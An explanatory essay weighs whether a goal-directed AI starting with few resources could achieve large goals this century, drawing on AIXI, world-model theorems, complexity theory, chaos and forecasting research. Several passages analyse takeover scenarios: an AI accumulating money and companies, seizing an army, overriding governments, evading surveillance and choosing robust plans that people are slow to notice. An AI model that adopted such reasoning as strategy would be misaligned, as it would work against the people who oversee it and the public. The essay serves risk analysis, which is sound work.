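# Could a goal-directed AI that starts with few resources achieve its goals in the real world this century?

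## What does the objection claim, and what does it concede?

Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence think that a goal-directed machine far better at thinking than people could start with almost nothing and still achieve its goals. They argue that it could turn its better thinking into money, technology and influence, and eventually get what it wanted whether people liked it or not. Others grant that such a machine is possible but doubt that it would get far, because the real world is complicated, slow and full of people who want other things.

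According to Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (in 2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (in 2014) argued that machine intelligence might make a large, rapid jump, and both imagined scenarios in which an AI soon comes to dominate humanity. Anderson (in 2010) and Lawrence (in 2016) disagreed, arguing that a complex environment limits prediction. Sotala thought these limits were real but could not rule out an AI gaining serious real-world capabilities in a fairly short time.

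### What the terms mean

The objection concerns goal-directed systems, meaning systems that choose their actions by predicting how well each will bring about some outcome, and that change them when circumstances change. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify, because it follows one fixed rule. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) puts the thermostat at one end of a spectrum and a perfect maximiser at the other. A perfect maximiser always takes the action that scores best on a single consistent measure of outcomes. No physical machine can be one, because the computation is intractable. Grace also imagines a housekeeping robot that runs on a huge list of if-then rules. It might tidy a house very reliably, but it is not goal-directed either, because it would not look for another way to do a task when the usual one failed.

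A system's initial resources are the money, computing power, equipment, access and helpers it has when it begins to pursue its goal. There is no exact line between few and many, but a system with only a rented server and an internet connection clearly starts with few, and one with a defence ministry's budget clearly starts with many.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Sotala instead uses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. On that definition, a superintelligence that achieved nothing would be close to a contradiction, so the dispute would be settled by definition rather than by evidence. Defining superintelligence as better thinking leaves open how much a machine with few other resources could achieve.

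### The argument in steps

1. A capable goal-directed machine is possible in principle: no law of physics or logic rules it out, whatever the time and resources needed.
2. To achieve a large goal in the real world, the machine needs more than thought. It has to predict accurately what its actions will lead to, run physical experiments, get hold of equipment, and either win the cooperation of other people or defeat them.
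3. A system that starts with few resources could not secure all this before the end of 2100.
4. So a goal-directed machine with a small start is not a danger for this century.

The objector gives up very little with the opening concession. Theorists have fully specified an ideal goal-seeker, AIXI, mathematically, and nobody fears it. In a reply to Yudkowsky, a writer at the economics website Econlib (2016) argued that, taken literally, there is a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios whatever else one believes, so the claim needs an unconditional probability and a date. That demand is fair, and it moves the question from what is possible in principle to what is feasible in practice, meaning achievable with the time, data, money and equipment that somebody could actually have.

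The conclusion is also limited to a goal-directed AI that starts with few resources. Someone who accepts all four steps can still worry that a government might give an AI control of an army, or that a terrorist might use one to design a weapon.

Objectors don't always make clear whether they mean that an AI starting with few resources could not achieve its goals or that it probably would not. The first claim is harder to defend, because a single workable route would refute it, and a system that thinks better than the objector might find one the objector missed. Even if the second claim is right, a small chance of something terrible can still be worth a good deal of worry.

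### Not soon, or not far

The third step, about securing these things before 2100, can be true for two different reasons. Nobody may build a capable goal-directed system in time, or somebody may build one that fails to secure them. These doubts are easy to confuse, but they depend on different evidence. Faster progress in AI laboratories weakens the first doubt but has much less bearing on how an AI would acquire a factory.

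*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. Eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely by 2100 argued with eleven who took the risk much more seriously. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people whom earlier research had identified as unusually accurate forecasters. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, thought that people could probably, at some point, build an AI able to create technology that could cause human extinction, but that they probably wouldn't build one in the next 77 years.

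Sceptics doubt that a goal-directed AI starting with few resources could achieve its goals in the real world this century, but their objection allows for a great deal of AI progress. The typical sceptic expected powerful AI before 2100. The study defined this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Blake also thought it conceivable that an AI would come up with "some super virus or nanobot".

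During a call with Wesley, a worried participant, the moderator asked Blake to choose between two possibilities. Either an AI powerful enough to cause extinction was unlikely to arrive in time, or it might arrive but then need much longer than a century because extinction is so hard to bring about. Blake ruled out neither. Wesley could not see how Blake could leave both open and still put the chance of catastrophe at around one in a thousand.

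If those two doubts were the only ones, independent and equally strong, a forecast of one in a thousand would give each stage only about a one in thirty chance of happening, which is a much firmer position than declining to rule something out. But a catastrophe also requires a system with a destructive goal, and Blake put much weight on what people decide to do in the meantime. With four or five such conditions, the forecast can be very low even if each doubt is moderate. So Blake's position is not incoherent, but it rests on factors unrelated to whether an AI could get far if it tried. A low forecast of catastrophe is therefore weak support for the claim that an AI could not get far.

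The two doubts are also connected. James, another sceptic, expected the machine to take longer to arrive than people think, then some further time to go wrong, and then a long time to do its worst damage. A system that arrives in 2090 has ten years left in the century, while one that arrives in 2030 has seventy. Expecting a late arrival is therefore also a reason to doubt that the system would have enough time, and anyone who comes to expect an earlier arrival has less reason for either doubt.

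Several of the sceptics argued that human extinction would require a whole series of uncertain steps, whose probabilities must be multiplied together. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all ten is about 11%. The worried participants made the same argument about survival, which also requires a whole series of things to go right. Neither argument settles much until somebody specifies the steps and how they depend on each other. A machine good enough to manage the third step is more likely to manage the fourth, and one that can retry after a failure has better odds than a single attempt would give it. Multiplying the probabilities as though the steps were independent makes the objection look stronger than it is.

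By the end of the call, the moderator suspected a deeper disagreement. Blake seemed to assign most of the probability to the many outcomes nobody had thought of, and agreed that this might be a fair description. Wesley asked why nearly all of those outcomes should be good for people. That is a good question, but it challenges only part of Blake's view. A complicated world does make any particular plan more likely to fail, including an AI's, but this doesn't show that a failed plan would leave everyone unharmed.

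### How much depends on the goal

How strongly the objection applies depends on the AI's goal. Hardly any of the requirements the objector lists would stand in the way of an AI that aims to earn a living online. It would need customers, a way to take payments, an account that somebody lets it hold, and enough income to rent the computers it runs on. It would have to predict events only a few days or weeks ahead. It wouldn't need a laboratory, and it could succeed without anyone else losing.

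Running a large company requires premises, suppliers, staff, legal standing, plans that stretch over years and the ability to beat rivals. People already do all of this, so intelligence with the right backing is clearly enough. It is less clear how a newcomer with a few thousand dollars and no legal standing would come to run such a company, or whether the owners would simply put it in charge. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, or to raise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law, and that never find murder the best way to do it. Grace also notes that large corporations already pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any single person's ability, and that people more or less keep them under control.

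Overriding all human opposition is a much harder goal. The system would have to foresee and defeat the responses of governments, armies and probably other AI systems, and afterwards keep its own power stations and chip factories running. Everything on the objector's list applies in full, and there is no precedent. It is also a strange thing to want unless it is easy to get. Grace remarks that control of the universe would help someone looking for romance if it took no effort to get, but it takes so much that nobody with that goal considers it. An AI might find it easier than a person would, but how much easier is a quantitative question that Grace does not think the usual arguments answer.

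There is no sharp line between these goals, because a system can pursue a modest aim on a large scale. In Grace's example, a thermostat gets a better algorithm, then control of the windows, then further improvements. Eventually it might upgrade the house, buy research, influence the owner's culture and build a mining empire, all to hold one room at 68 degrees. The scale comes from how relentlessly the system pursues its outcome. Time pressure limits that scale, since a player who cares most about winning a timed chess game has no use for investments that would bring returns next year.

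An objector can concede that an AI could earn a living online, and perhaps that it could run a company, and still conclude that the century is safe, provided that taking control of the world is the only dangerous goal. That assumption is doubtful, because an AI could do enormous damage without controlling the world. Blake gave far higher odds to a terrible catastrophe short of extinction than to extinction itself.

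### What has to be true for the objection to hold

The case against an AI achieving the larger goals from a small start rests on four claims, about prediction, time, resources and opposition. Money buys equipment, and willing helpers save time, so a system short of one thing may be able to trade another for it. The objector therefore has to show that the system would run out of such trades.

The claim about prediction, which Anderson and Lawrence pressed, is that the world is too complex for anyone, however clever, to foresee the results of a long plan well enough to carry it through. The claim about time is that experiments, construction and the spread of new technology take months or years no matter how fast the planner thinks. Ash, one of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, pointed out that even a technology an AI had invented would take time to deploy.

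On resources, the objector says that a system without money, robots or rights could not gather enough of them. Grace observes that the usual case for AI danger assumes the reverse, namely that an advantage in intelligence will eventually win out over any shortfall in other initial resources, and knows of no reason to believe it. (That leaves the assumption unsupported, which is not the same as false.)

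The objection's last point is that people would notice what the system was doing and stop it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Ike, another sceptic, said it would face eight billion people with a head start, along with armies, intelligence services and corporations that have an interest in surviving.

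## What does "possible in principle" prove about machines that can be built?

The objector concedes at the outset that a capable goal-directed machine is possible in principle, and two kinds of evidence support this. Theorists have mathematically defined an agent, AIXI, whose average performance no other agent can beat, but it is weak evidence about machines that anybody could build. The human brain is much better evidence, though only up to the human level, because it is a physical object that already pursues goals in the real world.

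### An ideal goal-seeker on paper

On each turn, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime, without knowing in advance how its environment works. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined three ideas to address this problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

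1. The agent takes every computable environment as a hypothesis. A computable environment is any rule that a computer program could follow to produce percepts in response to actions, including rules with an element of chance.
2. Simpler environments get more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, its starting weight is proportional to 2 to the power −K, so a 10-bit environment starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that predicted them.
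3. The agent works through every possible sequence of future actions and percepts, averages the reward over all the environments by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

In the notation of *Quantum AIXI* (2025), the action at turn t is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big]\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\prod_{j=t}^{m}\nu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j)$$

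The symbols mean the following:

- $a_t$ is the action at turn t, $e_t$ the percept that follows it, and $r_k$ the reward contained in percept $e_k$.
- $m$ is the last turn of the agent's life, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.
- $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu) stands for one environment, and $w_\nu$ is its current weight.
- $h_{<j}$ is everything that happened before turn j, so $\nu(e_j\mid h_{<j}a_j)$ is the probability, in environment $\nu$, of percept $e_j$ after that history and the action $a_j$.
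- $\arg\max$ picks the action for which everything to its right comes out largest.

The planning consists of alternating max and Σ operations. Each max corresponds to a choice by the agent, and each Σ sums over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probability.

### What the optimality covers

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. AIXI isn't necessarily the best agent in each individual environment. An agent built for chess could beat it at chess, at least until AIXI had learned the game.

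Hutter gives an example in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. In one environment action 1 leads to heaven, and in another action 0 does. However intelligent it is, an agent with no prior information has to pick one, and in one of the two environments that choice leads to hell. In a second example only one of many possible outputs earns a reward, and whatever order the agent tries them in, there is an environment where it gets all but the last one wrong. AIXI would have to guess a password just as any other agent would if there were a million equally likely options and no clues.

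So AIXI makes the best possible use of the information it has. How much information a real machine could get, and whether the best possible use of it would be enough to achieve a large goal, are left entirely open. The set-up also leaves out most of what the objector cares about. Thinking is free, because nothing happens in the environment until the agent has chosen its action. AIXI pays no rent, has no power cable and cannot run out of money. It cannot even represent itself as part of the world, since it is not computable and it considers only computable environments. (Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that deals with this last problem.)

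### What it would cost to run

No computer can run AIXI. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that this is because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so a machine checking every program could wait forever for some of them. A machine can only approach AIXI's choices in the limit, with ever more computation.

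Hutter therefore also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs at most l bits long that run for at most t steps per turn. A computer could in theory run it, and it is still, in a precise sense, at least as good as any other agent within those bounds. Each turn takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, about enough to store twelve letters, and t is a million steps, one turn takes about 1.27 × 10^36 steps. A supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second would need some 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe, to choose a single action. A computer a thousand times faster would allow programs only ten bits longer in the same time.

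Researchers can do much better by giving up the guarantee. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an approximation, published by Veness and colleagues in 2011, that samples possible futures at random (the Monte Carlo method) instead of working through them all. The same program learned to play noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a toy version of poker) and a simplified Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter called this a practical breakthrough. It was a real achievement, but these environments are tiny, and playing Pac-Man well is far easier than planning how to acquire a factory.

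Fourteen years later Genewein and colleagues, with Hutter among them, wrote that the theory had still not produced practical algorithms that scale. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a design for a combustion engine. But they also write that training a very large model to predict text can be viewed as approximating AIXI's way of predicting with limited resources. They conclude that the current approach could perhaps go a long way without hitting a theoretical barrier, and add that these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

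### The proof that already exists

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, considers a few hypotheses at a time rather than every computable one, and constantly makes mistakes. Yet people run companies, design chips and win wars. Human general intelligence therefore needs neither infinite computation nor much power. Anyone who argues that capable machines are impractical because of the computation AIXI requires has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out human intelligence.

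The brain's existence doesn't prove that engineers will build an equivalent this century, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it and there are no instructions for making one. It also doesn't show that anything can think far better than a person, but Genewein and colleagues give several reasons to expect that something can. Faster hardware speeds up a program's thinking, its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and its operators can copy it exactly, along with everything it has learned. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They think millions of fast copies of a human-level system might meet that standard if the copies could work together well.

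Human success also depended on more than the brain. Every successful person had a body, years of care from others and a language developed by earlier generations, and the largest human achievements took thousands of people working together. Human history is therefore weak evidence about what intelligence could do with only a rented server.

### Why a general agent needs a model of its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a broad class of agents can't act well without a world model, which they define as an estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action in each situation. A thermostat, which works on a small scale, acts well without understanding its surroundings.

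They assume a simple environment. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the agent can see the state completely, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. Its failure rate δ is measured against the best possible agent, so that with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent could. If this holds for all goals of up to n steps, anyone who can query the agent can recover the true probability P of each outcome with an error of at most

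$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event whose true probability is 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.011 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps.

The proof uses either-or goals. A competent agent pursues the option more likely to succeed, so its choice shows which option that is, and enough such choices determine the probability. The agent's behavior must therefore contain this information, whether or not anyone designed a model into the agent.

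Richens and colleagues also tested this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in line with the theorem as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step, because they can act perfectly without any model.

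From this, Richens and colleagues infer a limit on strong AI. If every agent that generalises well over long tasks contains an accurate model, then training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model. Accurate models of the real world are hard to learn because the world is open-ended and complex, and data are limited. Where learning a model isn't feasible, an agent isn't guaranteed to do well on long tasks. It would have to learn during the task, only as fast as it could interact with its surroundings. They expect the limit to be tighter in realistic environments, where an agent sees only part of what is going on.

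The theorem gives good support to the objector's second step, that achieving a large goal takes accurate prediction, but much weaker support to the third, that a system starting small could not manage it before 2100. It requires an agent to have correct probabilities, which is less than knowing what will happen. An agent that knows a coin is fair has a perfect model of the coin and still can't predict the toss. Because δ is measured relative to the best possible agent, an agent can also meet the standard in a world so unpredictable that even the best one usually fails. The theorem also concerns agents that are good at many goals. A system with one narrow aim, such as earning money by writing software, may need a model of only a small part of the world.

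The bound allows large relative errors about rare events, which supports the objector's case more than the main result does. An agent can be very competent and still have almost no idea how likely an unusual outcome is. A plan to override human opposition would involve situations that have never occurred, where a model learned from experience would probably be least accurate.

### Do hard problems make intelligence nearly useless?

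Computer scientists study how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible tours, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. Nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest tour and needs only moderately more computation as cities are added, and most experts think there isn't one.

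The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a sudden leap in machine intelligence. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes the general argument that most tasks that matter are hard in this sense, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Its rewards would then be only slightly larger too, and the gains would add up to little in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks nearly all of the premises are doubtful or false.

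The first argument, from computational complexity, is about finding exact solutions in the worst case, which is more than people usually need in practice. Researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem exactly for 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, which is close enough for a delivery company. Complexity theory also deliberately ignores constant factors, meaning differences in speed that don't depend on the size of the problem. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, so two agents whose computing time grows at the same rate can still differ enormously in what they get done. An agent can also buy more computers, a possibility that Naam's version of the argument excludes by assumption.

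Naam also suggested that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. This refutes the example, but diminishing returns are still a reasonable worry. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues (2020) that keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They answer that if programs could do the research, their number could grow 18-fold in little more than a year, assuming that usable computing power (counting better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They add that this covers only the thinking, and that the experiments would still have to be run.

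Gwern's remaining reply is that small advantages can have large effects. Based on their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and so would win 99.8% of five-game matches against him. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each extra neuron surely adds less than the one before, people have transformed the planet.

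This last reply is weaker than the others when the system starts with few resources. Chess players start with equal pieces, but a system with a rented server starts far behind its opponents. Gwern mentions that an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can make a billionaire's fortune, which is true of someone who already manages billions. On $5,000, the same advantage is worth $50 in the first year, and the investor would need about 70 years to end up with twice what they would otherwise have had. Compounding adds the most to the largest holdings, which at the outset belong to the system's opponents. To catch up, the system would need a large advantage, either in general or in an activity that requires little money.

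Still, Gwern's main point is right that complexity theory shows neither people nor machines can do everything, but hardly helps predict which would win a contest. Anyone who uses the theory to argue that an AI's abilities would be limited has to work out how much extra computing improves its performance on particular tasks, and how much money or power that improvement would bring.

### Do models have to be exact?

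Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the stronger claim, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that general AI is mathematically impossible. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). They say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can model complex systems well enough to predict them. They conclude that general AI is impossible, and so is any machine that exceeds people. They also stress that an AI would have to act in a world full of other complex systems, where they think inexact predictions would not be good enough.

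Rapaport replies that the argument proves much less than Landgrebe and Smith claim. An AI only has to do what intelligence does, by any method that works, so it doesn't have to reproduce a brain in detail. And Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the mathematics known today is inadequate. A proof of impossibility would also have to rule out every future method, as mathematicians did when they proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof, and at the crucial point they appeal to the opinions of eminent physicists.

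His most useful reply here is that exact prediction isn't required. People drive cars, hold conversations and raise children without a complete model of anything. They can act because their models leave out nearly everything, and an agent that tried to take in every detail could never act. A self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver, which doesn't require mathematical certainty. Landgrebe and Smith had also argued that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he didn't think it understood what it was saying.

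He seems clearly right that imperfect models are enough for human-level performance, because people have nothing better. That doesn't make them enough for every goal. A rough model of other people is plenty for running a shop. Defeating every government that might object would take a much better one, or a way of recovering when the model turned out to be wrong. Rapaport himself allows that if some superhuman feat really did need a perfect model, then so much the worse for that feat. (Landgrebe and Smith also argue that approximations drift exponentially away from reality, which is a point about chaos.)

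Genewein and colleagues discuss a more modest version of the worry, the "abstraction barrier", which their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed. Current systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would very probably not arrive at general relativity, however much text it read. If so, a machine that needed new concepts would have to test them against the physical world, and its progress would be limited by how fast experiments can be run. This could matter a great deal for a plan that depended on new physics, but it would hardly matter for running a company, because existing concepts are enough for that.

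### The limits that remain

Some limits apply to any machine at all, however clever. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds.

| Kind of limit | Examples | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light; minimum energy to erase a bit of information; maximum speed of computation; maximum information in a finite space | Unlimited computing in a finite machine |
| Real time | Weather, organisms and economies that no one can simulate precisely enough | Knowing the result of every experiment before running it |
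| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that finite space and energy do not allow; the time and energy that building takes | Turning any design into an object at once |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge; measurements of finite precision | Perfect prediction and control |
| Complexity | Problems whose cost grows too fast with their size | Exact answers to every large problem |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems; the problem of whether a program stops | An answer to every well-defined question |

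Physics does set limits, but they are very distant. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a 20-watt machine at that limit could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits every second. A system that starts with few resources would run out of money long before it reached this limit. Limits on observation, experiments and handling matter would also affect it much sooner.

Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from this list whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The same is true of earning a fortune or outwitting a government. None of the six limits rules out either, and people have done both.

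## Does an unpredictable world limit what intelligence can achieve?

Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next month, and a superintelligence couldn't either. Limits like this rule out some of the stranger stories about what a superintelligence might do. Sceptics also argue from them that an AI's long plans would soon go wrong, however clever the AI was. But the limits restrict forecasting much more than they restrict an AI's ability to adjust its actions as events unfold, which is enough to achieve many goals.

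### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures the starting position with an error $\varepsilon_0$, and errors grow at a rate $\lambda$, then after a time t the error is $\varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, $\varepsilon_{tol}$. The time this takes is the prediction horizon:

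$$T=\frac{\ln(\varepsilon_{tol}/\varepsilon_0)}{\lambda}$$

Because of the logarithm, better measurement lengthens the horizon very slowly.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses an idealised pinball table. Three disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them, and the player wants the ball to bounce among them for as long as possible. The table is flat and frictionless. If two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance apart, they hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points and leave at slightly different angles. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least five times as large (twice the 5 cm gap between the disks, divided by the 2 cm radius).

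Suppose the player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

In the formula, $\lambda$ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. A player who measures to a tenth of a millimetre and can tolerate an error of 2 cm has a horizon of 3.3 bounces. A player who measures a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, has a horizon of 11.9 bounces, only about 8.6 more. Measuring even more precisely doesn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that the velocity becomes less certain as the position becomes more certain. Thinking harder doesn't help either, because the geometry is already easy.

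### Why some skills have a low ceiling

Anderson and Lawrence applied this kind of reasoning to intelligence in general. As Sotala reports their argument, extra intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point, because the resources needed to look ahead grow exponentially with the number of steps. One of these resources is computation. If events can go three ways at every step, a planner looking ten steps ahead has 59,049 possible futures to consider, and one looking eleven steps ahead has 177,147. Longer forecasts also often need exponentially more measurements, because noise builds up.

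*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) comes to a similar conclusion about a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power. Weather simulations are useful for about ten days, after which they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Heninger and Johnson call this a low ceiling, meaning that the task is so hard that nothing could be very good at it. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) illustrates the idea with three games. Almost everyone learns to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't beat them at it. It couldn't plan many bounces ahead in pinball either. In chess, however, there was a lot of room to improve on the best human players, and machines have outplayed them since 1997.

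Some of what people would most like to predict may be chaotic, like pinball. According to AI Impacts, where the activity of neurons is chaotic, even a near-perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, an AI could not manipulate people by simulating them and trying out sentences until one worked. AI Impacts also dismisses the scenario in which an AI makes one remark that changes the listener's tone of voice in a later conversation and starts a chain of events ending in the AI's victory. At some point, the plan would depend on something that nobody could predict.

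That seems right, but it doesn't rule out ordinary persuasion. People predict each other well enough to sell cars and win elections without simulating neurons. Averages are also often predictable in a chaotic system, even when the details are not. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on 14 July can still tell how often it rains in July. Heninger and Johnson accept this, but warn that in some systems the averages also change unpredictably.

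Sotala's main reply to Anderson and Lawrence is that even if prediction has a limit, people may be far from it. In a large forecasting contest, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else, and predicting three times as far ahead apparently didn't take exponentially more effort.

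This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters were far from the limit, but weaker evidence that it is possible to do much better than the best ones. Sotala also notes, citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. The superforecasters' advantage was in predicting events up to a year away, and a plan to take over the world would probably take longer than that.

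### Steering takes less foresight than forecasting

A driver can cross a country without predicting the traffic, because they can react to each car as it appears. Similarly, a planner who can correct course only has to predict events up to the next correction.

In the pinball example, being able to correct the ball's course helps far more than launching it precisely. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position after every third bounce, to a tenth of a millimetre, and nudge it back on course just as accurately. Between nudges the error would grow 125-fold, to 1.25 cm, and a ball aimed at the middle of the next disk would still hit it. That player could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. A player who launches the ball with a million times more precision, but can't nudge it afterwards, can predict its path for only 12 bounces. The nudges work because they come every 3 bounces, and at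 the first player's precision the ball's path is predictable for 3.3 bounces.

Steering doesn't work for actions that allow no corrections. If an AI tried to take over a country's army and failed, it would probably not get a second attempt, so it would have to correctly predict the behavior of a great many people.

Slow or unclear feedback makes it hard for a planner to learn. A company that builds a chip factory, for example, may wait years to find out whether customers want the chips. Sotala cites a 1992 review by Shanteau, who listed weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions whose experts perform well, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers among those whose experts perform badly. A weather forecaster soon finds out whether a forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst faces a different problem each time and may never find out.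 An AI that learns from experience would have the same difficulty, although it could learn from many cases at once.

Hidden information is even harder to deal with. If a system doesn't know whether the police are watching it, it can't adjust until it finds out, and the police have strong reasons to keep their surveillance secret.

Making corrections also takes resources. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but that keeping it on a chosen course would require adjusting the inputs every day. A system with only a rented server might detect that its plan was going wrong but lack the resources to correct it.

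How much unpredictability limits an AI depends on its goal. An AI trying to earn money online sees results within days, loses little when it fails and can try again. Overriding all human opposition would involve irreversible steps, secretive opponents and reactions that nobody has observed, so unpredictability remains a serious obstacle to that goal.

A planner can also avoid relying on unpredictable events. Heninger points out that professional pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, and keeping it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Insurance companies make money without knowing whose house will burn down. An AI could similarly prefer plans that work in most scenarios, such as having several sources of income.

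Choosing a plan that needs no luck works well when the planner can choose its route freely, but opponents can take that choice away. They can act unpredictably on purpose or block the reliable routes first. A plan that needs no luck may also be obvious, and slow enough for people to notice.

### Would people with AI tools keep up?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman grant that future AI may far outperform today's people in many fields. But they doubt that an AI with long-term goals could take control, because it would have to beat people who had AI too. Those people could use systems with short-term goals to write software or design bridges, and could check the work piece by piece.

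Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but they think an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage. The further ahead a decision reaches, the more its outcome depends on chance, until even the most sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. Elaborate strategies with many branches work in chess but would be of little use in business or politics.

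As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite men's scores in the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors scored 7.4 on average, economists 7, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 and mayors 6.2. Yet those chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the skill these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, but leaders don't come from that group.

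These figures are weak evidence about machines. Medical schools select by examination and voters do not, so the averages partly reflect how people enter each profession. AI Impacts suggests that leaders may also need something like charisma, and that selecting for it may lower their average intelligence. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 at those with at least 250. If intelligence mattered less as decisions became larger and more complicated, we would expect the scores to fall. People also differ from each other far less than a superintelligence would differ from any of them.

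AI Impacts accepts that chaos makes additional intelligence less valuable, but thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller gap between such people and a superintelligence, but the gap could still be large.

Barak and Edelman mostly argue against long-range strategies, but a system can pursue a long-range goal without one. It could try to become rich over twenty years by doing whatever looks most profitable each month, as many business owners do. The short-term skills that Barak and Edelman expect AI to have would then be enough. They could fairly answer that people would have the same skills available through their tools. But then the outcome depends on whether people really have tools as good as the AI's and use them as quickly,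 and on who starts with more money and equipment, rather than on chaos.

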